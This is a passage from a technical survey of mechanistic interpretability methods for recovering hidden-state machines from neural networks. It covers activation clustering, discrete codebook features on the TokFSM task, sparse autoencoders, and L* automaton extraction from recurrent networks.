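The theory also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If x is more than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. The machine is then more likely to move to a given other state than to stay put, so an A from one step ago is evidence against state 1, while an A from two steps ago is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, and a network with one head learned an incomplete version of the belief triangle and made worse predictions. A network with two heads handled the alternating signs by using one head for each.

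A network's final activations can match the correct beliefs even if the network never updated a belief recursively. In this one-layer network, attention recomputes from the individual symbols at every position, and only the MLP's output resembles the result of a Bayesian update.

### Clustering activations into states

To fit a linear probe, an analyst needs the correct belief for every training input. Clustering needs no labels, so it could also be useful when the machine is unknown. *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X's single-author preprint, tests this on machines whose states are known. X posted it in May 2026 and revised it that October. In the revised experiment, all the machines have four states and the same transition probabilities, but their emissions make the states easy, moderately hard or hard to tell apart. X trained five networks at each level of difficulty, and all 15 came within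 0.02 nats per symbol of the loss of an exact Bayesian predictor.

The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on many sequences and record the activation at every position.
2. Sort the activations into four clusters with K-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.
3. Count how often each cluster follows each other cluster in the sequences, and convert the counts into a 4 × 4 table of transition probabilities.
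4. Pair the clusters with the machine states one to one, choosing the pairing that agrees best with the true states.
5. Compare each row of the table with the corresponding row of the true transition matrix, and average the KL divergence over the rows.

Only the last two steps, which evaluate the result, use the true states. A score of 0 means the recovered table is exactly right.

| Emissions | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
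|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | about 0.270 | 0.355 |

With hard emissions, the trained networks did no better than the controls.

#### Why the untrained network does so well

In the easy case, the trained network scored 0.114 and an untrained network of the same design scored 0.120, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels (lower is better). The untrained network therefore achieved 0.259 of the trained network's 0.265 improvement over shuffled labels.

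A network with random weights still gives each symbol its own vector, so activations with the same current symbol tend to lie close together. With easy emissions, the symbol is a good clue to the state, so clusters that mostly reflect the current symbol also roughly match the machine's states. An analyst who counts which cluster follows which then gets a rough copy of the machine's transition table. Those transitions come from the order of the symbols in the data, so they can appear even if the network hasn't learned them.

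The easy result therefore doesn't show whether training taught the network the machine's states. The trained network learned something, since it predicts almost perfectly and a random network can't, but the clusters don't detect what it learned. X's probe for belief states had the same problem, with nearly equal errors for trained and untrained networks.

With medium emissions, a single symbol indicates less about the state, so a good estimate has to combine several symbols with suitable weights. A network can learn those weights in training, which probably explains why the trained networks now did better than the untrained ones by 0.049 on average, more than a third of the total improvement over shuffled labels. This is evidence of learning, but it comes from only five training runs, and most of the recovery still didn't depend on training.

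X also measured how much the current cluster helps to predict the next one. It helped clearly with easy emissions, less with medium ones, and not meaningfully with hard ones. A second set of transition probabilities gave the same overall pattern.

#### Why good predictors can have no recoverable clusters

The hard case needs a different explanation, because those networks also came close to the best possible predictions. A broader benchmark by X, covering six kinds of machine with three random seeds each, suggests one. The table gives scores for four of the machines, each with four states. It compares clusters of activations after the second, final layer with clusters of the initial embeddings, which reflect only the current symbol and its position, and with clusters of the exact beliefs. The last column gives the score for assigning every transition a probability of 1/4, calculated as ln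 4 minus the entropy of the true transitions.

| Machine | Activations | Embeddings | Exact beliefs | All transitions equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy emissions | 0.265 | 0.311 | 0.073 | 0.436 |
| Ambiguous emissions | 0.441 | 0.448 | 0.565 | 0.436 |
| States that tend to persist | 0.388 | 0.473 | 0.050 | 0.667 |
| Nearly random transitions | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.067 | 0.000 |

When the emissions were ambiguous, the table recovered from activations was no better than one with equal probabilities throughout. Clustering the exact beliefs didn't work either, and its score varied widely between seeds, so the network and the way it encodes beliefs can't be the only cause. If the symbols reveal little, an ideal observer is rarely confident about the state, and its beliefs stay near the middle of the range of possible beliefs. K-means will still divide them into four groups, but there is no reason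 to expect each group to correspond to one machine state.

On the easy machine, by contrast, clusters of exact beliefs scored 0.073, far better than the 0.265 for clusters of activations. Good clusters were therefore possible, but K-means didn't find them in the activations. It groups activations by overall distance, and differences unrelated to the belief, such as which symbol came last, can dominate that distance. A linear probe can ignore such differences because it is trained on labels.

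The embeddings alone scored nearly as well as the full network in most cases. The exception was the machine whose states tend to persist, where the score improved from 0.473 at the embeddings to 0.388 at the last layer. Earlier symbols are especially useful for this machine because it has probably been in the same state for several steps.

For the machine with nearly random transitions, the clusters agreed with the true states only 25.7% of the time, where chance is 25%. Yet this machine has the best score in the table for activations, 0.027. Almost any table with similar numbers in every cell will match a nearly uniform transition matrix, so a low score means little without checking the clusters against the true states.

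#### A sparse autoencoder did not help

K-means assigns each activation to a single cluster. If the network stores several features in superposition, a method that separates them first might give better states. A common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a long list. X trained one on the activations and used its features to recover the transitions, but the result was no better than without the autoencoder.

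X used one fixed configuration, so a different size or degree of sparsity might have worked better. Sparse autoencoders may also have a more basic limitation, because they are trained to reconstruct activations and their training objective doesn't favor features that predict one another from step to step. A belief also varies continuously, so a handful of on-or-off features may describe it poorly.

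### Forcing the network into a state

X also tested whether the clusters affect the network's output. In state forcing, X replaced the activation at position 20 with the average activation of one cluster. If this average represents machine state i, the network's prediction for the next symbol should match row i of the matrix product TE, because the machine makes one transition from state i before it emits another symbol.

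The table shows how far the predictions were from this target in the six-machine benchmark, again measured by KL divergence.

| Machine | No replacement | Matching cluster | Wrong cluster | Average over the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy emissions | 0.438 | 0.107 | 0.404 | 0.136 |
| Ambiguous emissions | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| States that tend to persist | 0.358 | 0.068 | 0.475 | 0.103 |
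| Nearly random transitions | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

For the easy and persistent machines, intervening with the matching cluster moved the prediction most of the way to the target, while intervening with a wrong cluster did not. For the machine with nearly random transitions, the choice of cluster made no difference because all its states lead to almost the same prediction.

The last column gives the result when X averaged activations by the machine's true state instead of by cluster. This worked slightly worse, even though it used the correct labels. The network's input doesn't include the true state, and the symbols sometimes suggest the wrong one. Averaging by true state mixes these misleading symbol histories with clear ones and probably produces a less confident prediction.

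An average may also be a vector that the network never produces. X therefore ran a second kind of intervention, the donor swap, which replaces an activation with a real one from another sequence. In the revised experiment, donor swaps and state forcing both had clear effects specific to the chosen state when emissions were easy, but these effects weakened as emissions became more ambiguous.

In the six-machine benchmark, these interventions replaced the vector after the last layer, where the prediction depends only on that vector. The results therefore show that the output layer treats the cluster averages much like machine states. They can't show that the network uses those states in earlier computation, or that it would carry a forced state forward to the next position.

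### A window of recent symbols

If a network doesn't update a belief recursively, it may use only the last few symbols. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested this on a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained on a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. Its attention concentrated on a few recent positions.

They compared the network with a linear predictor that uses only the last n symbols and has no state that it updates. Each symbol in this window adds to the score of each possible next symbol an amount that depends only on what the symbol is and how far back it occurred. For n = 8, the window can be written as 24 numbers, three for each position, which fit in the network's 64-number activations.

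Dai and colleagues first trained a linear probe to read the window from the activations. Predictions based on the probe's output were poor before attention but about as accurate as the window predictor's after it, so attention had collected the recent symbols in a form that a linear map could read. They then combined this probe with the best possible weights for the window predictor and compared the result with the network's own output weights. The difference between the two sets of weights shrank as the window lengthened and levelled off at about six symbols. With a window of eight symbols, they were nearly identical.

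A single layer can't carry a belief forward through a long sequence, so the absence of recursion isn't surprising. We learn more from what the network does instead. Piotrowski and colleagues' network also added up separate contributions from earlier symbols, with weights that faded with distance. When the weights fade quickly, this sum is hard to distinguish from a fixed window. If each step back multiplies the weight by 0.55, a symbol six steps back has less than 3% of the current symbol's weight.

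A window of recent symbols also explains why probes for belief states succeed so easily. In a noisy machine that changes state often, the last few symbols contain nearly all the available information about the current state, so a probe can do well on a network that only records those symbols. Dai and colleagues found related evidence in Qwen-3-1.7B, a pretrained language model that had to learn an unfamiliar hidden Markov model from a long sequence in its prompt. For a machine with slow transitions and noisy emissions, a linear probe could read the correct belief in the first few layers. But replacing the entire activation steered the prediction towards the one implied by the inserted belief only in later layers.

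The choice of machine limits how well such experiments can distinguish a model that tracks state from one that only reads a window of recent tokens. In the hidden Markov models used here, old evidence fades, so a short window loses little accuracy. A fixed-length window is not enough for flip-flop strings, where the bit to remember may lie any number of instructions back, or for parity, where a single early 1 changes every later answer.

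## Training with discrete codes and reading states from them

When analysts cluster a trained network's activations, the clusters may ignore differences that the network relies on. Tamkin and colleagues remove those differences by restricting parts of the network, during training and afterward, to outputs from a learned list of vectors. The list is called a codebook, and each vector in it is a code. If the network gives each machine state its own code, an analyst can read the state by checking which code is active.

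### Replacing an activation with codes

Suppose one component of a network outputs an activation *a* with N numbers. Its codebook contains C codes, c₁ to c_C, each also with N numbers. In every forward pass, the codebook layer takes three steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between *a* and every code, a·cᵢ / (|a||cᵢ|), which measures how closely their directions agree.
2. It selects the k codes with the highest similarity.
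3. It adds up these k codes and passes on the sum in place of *a*.

If the activation is (3, 1) and the codebook contains the codes (1, 0), (3, 3) and (−1, 2), the cosine similarities are 0.95, 0.89 and −0.14, so with k = 1 the layer outputs (1, 0). It does so even though (3, 3) is nearer to the activation in ordinary distance, because cosine similarity ignores length. The activation (5, 1) also produces (1, 0), so later layers receive the same vector in both cases. With k = 2, the output for (3, 1) is (1, 0) + (3, 3) = (4, 3).

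Tamkin and colleagues give each attention head its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before a linear map projects it into the residual stream. Each MLP block also has its own codebook, which acts on the block's output before the block adds it to the stream. Their four-layer network for TokFSM, the random walk over 100 two-digit states, has 16 heads and four MLP blocks. With codebooks on all of them and k = 1, the final residual stream is therefore the sum of a token embedding and the contributions of 20 codes.

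They start with an ordinary transformer that has already learned the task, insert the codebooks, and continue training the whole network on the sum of two losses:

loss = next-token loss + λ · MSE(codebook output, activation)

The second term is the mean squared error between the codebook's output and the activation it replaces, and λ is 1. Without this term, the codes often grew and made training unstable, because the selection step ignores their length. In the example, the term would pull the code (1, 0) towards (3, 1). Its gradient moves only the codes, not the activations, which Tamkin and colleagues found important for preserving the network's abilities.

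Because selecting a code is a discrete step, a tiny change to the activation usually leaves the selection, and therefore the output, unchanged, so the true gradient through this step is zero. The straight-through estimator, a standard workaround, passes the gradient back as if the codebook had copied its input. Among the codes, only the selected ones receive gradients.

#### How much one code can carry

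A choice among 10,000 codes carries log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, which Tamkin and colleagues round up to 14. Identifying one of 100 states takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The network also has to distinguish 686 combinations of a state and its successor's first digit. That makes 786 situations in total, and identifying one of them takes 9.6 bits. By comparison, a vector of 1,024 numbers stored at 4 bits each carries 4,096 bits.

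One code can therefore hold more than enough information to identify the current state, but far too little to copy an activation. This limit doesn't determine what the codes represent. With 10,000 codes, a network could use 100 different codes for each state, or one code for each of the 1,000 legal pairs of successive states, so experiments are needed to find out whether the codes match the machine's states.

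### What the restriction costs

Tamkin and colleagues trained several versions of the model on TokFSM. The bits per codebook in the table are calculated from the number of ways to choose k codes. A transition in the model's generated sequences is legal if it follows an edge of the graph.

| Codebooks on | k | Codes in each codebook | Bits per codebook | Loss | Next-token accuracy | Legal transitions |
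|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| attention | 1 | 2,000 | 11 | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 13 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 39 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 184 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 1,112 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

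Adding codebooks only to the attention heads reduces performance very little. But the MLP blocks still output ordinary continuous vectors, which can carry the state without any code representing it. When the MLP blocks also have codebooks, performance approaches that of the original only if each codebook combines many codes. A state may then correspond to a combination of 16 or 128 codes, which is harder to read.

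The analysis of states uses the version with k = 1 on both attention and MLP blocks. This version is the easiest to read but the worst at the task, with more than a third of its transitions illegal. Even so, its next-token accuracy fell by only 1.09 percentage points. In a summary for FAR AI, a research organisation, Tamkin and colleagues likewise write that the bottleneck usually reduces this accuracy by less than 5%. Accuracy misses most of the problem because it counts only the model's top guess, while a generated sequence also depends on how much probability the model gives to wrong digits.

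The loss doesn't fully explain the illegal transitions. If a model gives a share ε of its probability to illegal successors, its loss on that transition is at least −ln(1 − ε) above the minimum. Since the loss was 1.269 and the floor is about 1.160, the model gave illegal successors at most about 20% of its probability on average on real walks. In the model's own sequences, 36% of transitions were illegal. If Tamkin and colleagues sampled from the unaltered probabilities, the model does worse on its own output than on real data. One possible reason is that an illegal transition creates a history that never occurred in training.

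Training is a more likely cause of the poor performance than a shortage of codes, since 13.3 bits are enough to distinguish every state. Across the 20 codebooks of the k = 1 model, only 13,855 of 200,000 codes (7%) activated on 10,240 test sequences. A code that no activation selects gets no gradient, so it may never come into use. But starting with fewer codes lowered accuracy, so the extra codes seem to help during training even if most end up unused.

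#### A different network

Tamkin and colleagues also removed parts of the training method to see which ones mattered. On TokFSM, they used the version with codebooks only on attention heads for these tests.

| Training method | Legal transitions |
|---|---|
| Start from the trained network, train everything | 96.39% |
| Start from random weights, train everything | 52.35% |
| Freeze the trained network, train only the codebooks on both losses or the original loss | 58.48% |
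| Freeze the trained network, train the codebooks only to reconstruct activations | 43.44% |

The 58.48% result comes from training the codebooks on the original next-token loss. Random digits would produce legal transitions 10% of the time, so all of these variants learned something, but only the full method came close to the original network. Tamkin and colleagues didn't tune each variant exhaustively, which may exaggerate the differences. They also don't give this comparison for the k = 1 model with codebooks on both kinds of component.

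For recovering a machine, the most important result is that codebooks could not replace the original activations while the rest of the network was frozen. Those activations did not already cluster tightly around a few vectors, so the network had to reorganise them to fit the codes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method interprets a new network rather than the original one. Any states in its codes show how a transformer can represent the machine under this restriction, but the original transformer may have represented it differently.

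### Codes that correspond to states

In the k = 1 model, Tamkin and colleagues looked at the sequences on which each code activates. They number the layers from 0 to 3. In the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 3, they found two useful families:

- **State codes** activate on the second digit of a particular state. Code 2543 in layer 2, for example, activates on the 0 of state 40.
- **State-plus-digit codes** activate on the first digit of the next state, when it follows a particular state. One such code would activate on the 2 in 18-2.

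The same MLP block therefore holds different information at different positions. After a complete state, the block's code identifies that state. One digit later, the code identifies both the state and the new digit, both of which the network needs in order to predict the digit after that.

No state codes appear in layer 0 because its MLP block receives only the current digit. The attention heads and the MLP block in each layer work in parallel on the same input, so attention has not yet brought in information from other digits. The layer 0 MLP block used just 11 codes, which activate on individual digits. The MLP blocks in layers 1, 2 and 3 used 1,027, 943 and 247 codes.

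Tamkin and colleagues measured how well the state codes identify states by treating each code as a classifier. A code's recall is the share of a state's occurrences on which it activates, and its precision is the share of its activations that fall on that state. For each code, they searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Each of the 786 situations can have its own code, even though the situations far outnumber the neurons in an MLP block.

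Single neurons are a weak baseline, however. If the network stores states in superposition, a linear probe might recover them even when no single neuron corresponds to one. The comparison therefore shows that codes are easier to read than neurons, but not that they contain information a probe would miss.

Many codes fit neither family. Some activate on all states that begin with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although those states have nothing in common in a random graph. These codes may help later layers identify the full state, or they may have no use. Others follow no pattern that Tamkin and colleagues could find.

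Code 2527 in layer 1 activates after the digits 4, 8, 9 regardless of where one state ends and the next begins. It activates on the last digit of 04-89, where the machine is in state 89, and on the 9 in 48-90, where the machine has just left state 48. The correct next digits therefore depend on different states. An analyst who labelled this code from a few examples of only one of these cases could easily mistake it for a state code.

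#### Why later layers merge states

Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it activates on only one state, or one combination of a state and a following digit. Purity was very high in the first layer where these codes appear and declined in later layers. The statement in a Stanford AI Lab blog post that almost every machine state gets a separate code therefore describes the earlier layers better than the last one. The last MLP block used 247 codes for 786 situations, which means many situations must share a code.

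Pairs of situations that shared a code had much more similar next-token distributions than random pairs did. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network first identifies the state and then predicts the next digit. Near the output, it no longer needs to distinguish situations that require the same prediction.

For example, suppose 39 is the only successor of state 00 that starts with 3, and 29 is the only successor of state 18 that starts with 2. The next digit must be 9 after both 00-3 and 18-2, so the last layer can use the same code for both without making the prediction worse. Such cases should be common. When each state has ten random successors out of 100, about 61% of the possible combinations of a state and the first digit of its successor leave only one possible next digit. These several hundred combinations need only ten different predictions.

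Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give another reason why a network might merge features. They consider a single on-or-off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron activates only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it activates on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the average loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to mixtures of features.

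Their example depends on having fewer neurons than features to distinguish. The last codebook in the TokFSM model had 10,000 codes, so a shortage of codes probably isn't the main reason for its merged states, unless the model effectively couldn't start using unused codes during training. A shortage may matter more in language models, which have far too many features for each to get its own code.

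Merging by prediction also differs from merging equivalent states in an automaton, because the last layer may merge states that agree only on the next digit. The combinations 00-3 and 18-2 share their next digit but lead to states 39 and 29, which have different successors. An automaton with one state per last-layer code would therefore lose transitions that the network still gets right by rereading the digits.

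### Swapping one state for another

A code can identify a state even if the rest of the network ignores it. To test whether the network uses the codes, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with one that belongs to another state, then ran the rest of the forward pass. They measured the result with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric distance between probability distributions:

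JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

To score the swap, they measured how far the network's prediction diverged from the new state's distribution, and divided the value after the swap by the value before it. The score is 1 if the swap has no effect and 0 if the prediction matches the new state's distribution exactly.

Changing the state codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction most of the way to the new state's, averaged over 500 random state transitions. With state-plus-digit codes, the prediction became almost identical to the new state's. Changing the codes in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The information that determines the prediction is therefore spread over several MLP layers.

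Swapping the codes gives stronger evidence than swapping the whole final activation, which would guarantee the new prediction. The embedding of the current digit and the outputs of the attention heads still came from the original sequence, but the swapped codes outweighed them. Part of the effect may be nearly automatic, because the last MLP block adds its code directly to the vector that determines the network's prediction.

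The swaps also don't show whether a code represents the state or only the next-digit prediction, since either would produce the measured effect. To distinguish them, one could swap the codes of two states whose successors start with the same digits but end in different ones. This shouldn't change the immediate prediction, but it should change the prediction one digit later if the network carries the state forward from that position. If the network instead identifies the state again from the earlier digits, which are still in the input, the later prediction won't change.

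### From codes to a transition table

Tamkin and colleagues measured how far the swaps moved the predictions, but they did not extract a transition table. Their method would make one fairly easy to obtain:

1. For each state i, record which codes are active in the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 3 on its second digit.
2. Take a sequence that ends in a different state, set these codes at its last position, and read the probability p(a | i) of each next digit a.
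3. Append a digit a, set the state-plus-digit codes for i and a at the new position, and read the probability p(b | i, a) of each following digit b.
4. Multiply the two probabilities to get the entry for the successor with the digits a and b.
5. Repeat this with other sequences, average the results, and compare them with the true graph.

In symbols, the entry for state j, written with the digits ab, is

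T̂ᵢⱼ = p(a | i) · p(b | i, a)

Suppose two of the ten successors of state 18 start with 0, and one of them is 00. After the codes for 18 are set, a perfect network gives the first 0 a probability of 0.2. After the codes for 18-0 are set, it gives the second 0 a probability of 0.5. The product is 0.1, the correct transition probability. Step 3 has to set codes again because the original digits remain in the input, and the network could otherwise recover the old state from them through attention.

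The result would be a table of what this network predicts from each state, including its mistakes. If the k = 1 model gives about 64% of its probability to legal successors in this test, as it does in the sequences it generates, the ten legal successors would average 6.4% each. The other 36% would be spread over 90 illegal successors, averaging 0.4% each. A threshold between these values could recover the correct graph if the errors are spread evenly, but if they concentrate on a few illegal successors, the extracted machine will contain transitions that don't exist. Varying the sequence in step 2 would also show whether the prediction depends only on the codes or also on what came before.

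#### Why counting codes is weaker evidence

A simpler approach is to run the network on ordinary data and count which state code follows which. On 10,240 walks of 64 states, this would give about 645 observations for each of the 1,000 edges in the graph. If the codes identify states accurately, the counts will match the true transition table almost perfectly.

But those counts mainly reflect the data, as with X's untrained networks on the easy hidden Markov models. A network that recognised pairs of digits and predicted the next digit at random would produce the same table.

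Running the network on random digits would separate the two sources of structure. Every state would follow every other state equally often, so a table of counts would be nearly uniform. The table from interventions should still show the learned transitions if the codes control the prediction.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for a similar decomposition without changing the network. Bricken and colleagues train one to approximate each activation x as a weighted sum of directions:

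x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is its strength. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the other symbols are learned weights and constants. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so that only a few features are active at once. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activations and between 512 and 131,072 features.

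The main practical difference is that a sparse autoencoder analyses the original network, while codebooks require extra training that turns it into a different one. However, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations only approximately, and the features it finds may not be the ones the network uses. In a codebook network, a component passes only its codes to later layers, so the codes are part of the computation.

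Sparse autoencoders also assume that a feature is a direction whose strength can vary continuously, while Tamkin and colleagues assume it is a point that is either active or not. They argue that directions can be ambiguous because a single direction can carry several features at different strengths. For instance, if a network computes the scores x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 from the strength x of one feature, the first score is highest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2, so one direction encodes three categories.

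Another problem with sparse autoencoders is that the penalty makes most activations small or zero, and an analyst can overlook important information in the small ones. Discrete codes avoid this because an inactive code contributes nothing.

Codes can be ambiguous, because one code can cover several features, as with the merged states, and a network with k above 1 can represent a feature with a combination of codes. Codes are also poorly suited to quantities that vary by degree. TokFSM avoids this problem because the last few digits always identify the state with certainty. In a hidden Markov model, the belief state can take infinitely many values, and a network with k = 1 would have to round it to one of a limited number of codes or spread it over several layers. Tamkin and colleagues did not test codebooks on a hidden Markov model, and X's sparse autoencoder had not helped with one.

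#### Features that behave like automata

Bricken and colleagues found groups of features in their language model that behave like small finite state machines. One feature makes certain tokens more likely. When the model outputs one of those tokens, the token activates another feature, which affects the next token.

The simplest machine has one state. A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, makes tokens that continue a base64 string more likely, and these tokens activate the same feature again. A machine with two states produces variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE by alternating between a feature that activates on the capitalised words and one that activates on the underscores. The tokenizer splits many Tamil characters into two tokens, and another pair of features alternates between the first token and the second. Four features together model the basic structure of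 HTML.

Unlike the machines in this field's controlled experiments, these make their transitions through the text, and no feature passes a state directly to another. Bricken and colleagues also point out that the model learned each feature to predict ordinary text, not to work with the others, and that the features interact because the text contains regular patterns. They suggest that reinforcement learning could produce features that adapt to one another through generated tokens, because it trains the model on the consequences of its own output.

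The number of states also depends on the size of the autoencoder. The examples above come from an autoencoder with 512 features. In larger ones, a single feature often splits into several more specific ones, so the same behaviour becomes a machine with more states. With many more features, one sequence of states follows a standard phrase from software licences almost word by word. Ordinary text has no known machine, so there is no correct number of states to compare these results with. The diagrams describe real regularities in the model's behaviour, but they are not a recovered transition table of the kind TokFSM would allow.

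### Later work on discrete and sparse networks

The version that Tamkin and colleagues published at ICML in 2024 makes the same claims about the finite state machine as their 2023 preprint. Both versions also apply the method to language models with up to 410 million parameters, where it reduced performance more than one might expect from next-token accuracy on TokFSM.

On Wikipedia text, the largest model predicted 50.52% of tokens correctly without codebooks and 46.68% with codebooks on its attention heads and k = 8. A model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks scored 46.75%, so the codebooks here lowered accuracy about as much as using a model less than half the size. They could still be useful for controlling the model's output. Setting the codes associated with football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. But many codes in this larger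 model had no clear interpretation.

Discrete codes can also be hard to interpret in other kinds of networks. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) examines agents that use discrete codes to represent a learned model of their environment, the game-like world Crafter. The codes were inconsistent, and nothing guaranteed that each had a unique meaning. This shows that making activations discrete is not enough to make them interpretable, but it doesn't contradict the TokFSM results, because Tamkin and colleagues used a different architecture and task.

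*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises codebook features for changing the architecture, slowing the model down and relying mainly on qualitative judgements of interpretability. The last criticism is less true of TokFSM, where the known states allow precise measurements. But in Tamkin and colleagues' tests, the 410-million-parameter model generated 69% fewer tokens per second with codebooks, or 51% fewer with a faster search for the best codes.

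*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the memory and computation needed to store and search a large codebook. The network numbers its features and computes each feature's vector from the binary digits of its number, rather than learning the vector. Apart from a small set of basic directions, every vector has coordinates of +1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The sign of each coordinate depends on whether a selected group of the binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones. "Parity" in the title refers to this rule, not to training the network on parity. Any two vectors are guaranteed to be nearly at right angles, with an inner product of at most 2/√d + 1/d in magnitude.

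The network also searches its features in a hierarchy, so it doesn't have to compare every feature with every activation. In early experiments, up to 90% of the features fell out of use, like the unused codes in TokFSM. Rescaling each feature's score by its own running average and spread solved this.

Mack and colleagues trained models whose features are part of the forward pass, as codes are, but can vary in strength instead of being only on or off. The models had about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. At the larger size, they estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary transformer with similar abilities. Their models performed at least as well as sparse autoencoders when probes had to rely on a few features, and better in several tests of steering and causal intervention.

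This line of work has moved towards language models, where nobody knows the correct states. The evidence that a transformer can assign codes to the states of a known machine still appears to come mainly from the original TokFSM experiments, which used one random graph and a task in which the last three digits are enough for every prediction. A codebook network trained on parity or a group product would have to combine information from the whole sequence, and its codes might correspond to partial products or classes of states instead of the machine's current state.

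## Extracting the transition table with queries and counterexamples

To read a transition table from TokFSM's codes, researchers must retrain the network with codebooks and then work out which code belongs to which state. An older approach works on an ordinary network without either step. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a regular language from a teacher who already knows it. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use a trained network as the teacher.

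### L* on a small language

L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a complete proposed DFA is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

L* keeps the query answers in an observation table. Each row is a prefix, each column is a suffix, and each entry records whether the prefix followed by the suffix belongs to the language. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state, which is the Myhill-Nerode test with a short list of suffixes instead of all of them.

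For (01)*, the language of the empty string, 01, 0101 and so on, L* can proceed as follows:

1. It starts with the empty string as its only prefix and its only suffix. The empty string belongs to the language, so the row is "accept".
2. It extends the prefix by one symbol. Both 0 and 1 have the row "reject", which is new, so L* adds 0 as a second prefix. The extensions of 0 are 00 ("reject") and 01 ("accept"), and neither row is new.
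3. Every extension now has the same row as some prefix, so L* can build a DFA with one state per distinct row. The accepting state leads to the rejecting state on either symbol. The rejecting state stays put on 0 and leads back to the accepting state on 1.
4. L* proposes this DFA. It accepts 11, which isn't in the language, so the teacher returns 11 as a counterexample.
5. The DFA sent 0 and 1 to the same state, but 01 is in the language and 11 is not. L* therefore adds the suffix 1. The row for 1 is now different from the other two, so L* adds 1 as a third prefix.

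| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | A |
| 0 | reject | accept | B |
| 1 | reject | reject | G |
| 00 | reject | reject | G |
| 01 | accept | reject | A |
| 10 | reject | reject | G |
| 11 | reject | reject | G |

The first three prefixes have three distinct rows, which gives three states. The table also contains every transition. For example, the prefix 0 leads to B and 01 leads to A, so B leads to A on 1. L* found the correct machine, including the garbage state G, with 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries, using only accept and reject labels.

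### A neural network as the teacher

A network can answer a membership query by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are much harder. If two DFAs with n and m states disagree on any string, they disagree on one with at most n + m − 2 symbols, so a computer can compare them by testing every string up to that length. This limit can't be calculated for a network because its number of states is unknown, since each longer string may produce a new activation. Weiss and colleagues think the exact problem is likely intractable and use an approximation.

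The simplest approximation is to test the proposed DFA on random strings, but this becomes slow once the DFA is nearly right. Weiss and colleagues therefore divide the network's activation space into regions, or cells, and treat each cell as a state of a second, rougher automaton. They then look for disagreements between this automaton and the DFA that L* proposed:

1. All activations start out in a single cell.
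2. Starting from the empty string, the search appends one symbol at a time and records which cell the activation falls in. It follows the same symbols through the DFA and matches each cell with the DFA state it reaches. It continues only from the first activation it finds in each cell, so that activation's transitions stand for the whole cell.
3. If the network and the DFA classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the DFA.
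4. If a cell matches two different DFA states, either the DFA or the cell must be wrong. The search finds a suffix that separates the two DFA states, appends it to the strings that reached the cell, and runs the network on the results. If the network disagrees with the DFA, L* gets a counterexample. If it agrees, the network does distinguish these strings, so the search splits the cell and starts again.
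5. If the search ends without a conflict, it accepts the DFA.

To split a cell, Weiss and colleagues use a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the points it separates. Each ordinary split adds only one cell. Every counterexample reveals a real error in the DFA, because the network has classified that string differently.

The search can still accept a wrong DFA. Suppose a network recognises (01)* perfectly, and L* proposes the two-state DFA from step 3 of the worked example. The empty string and 0 start out in the same cell but reach different DFA states. The network also distinguishes them, so the search splits the cell. If 0 and 1 then share a cell, the search may continue only from 0, in which case it never tries 11, finds no conflict and accepts the wrong DFA. If 0 and 1 are in separate cells, the search continues from both and finds the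 counterexample.

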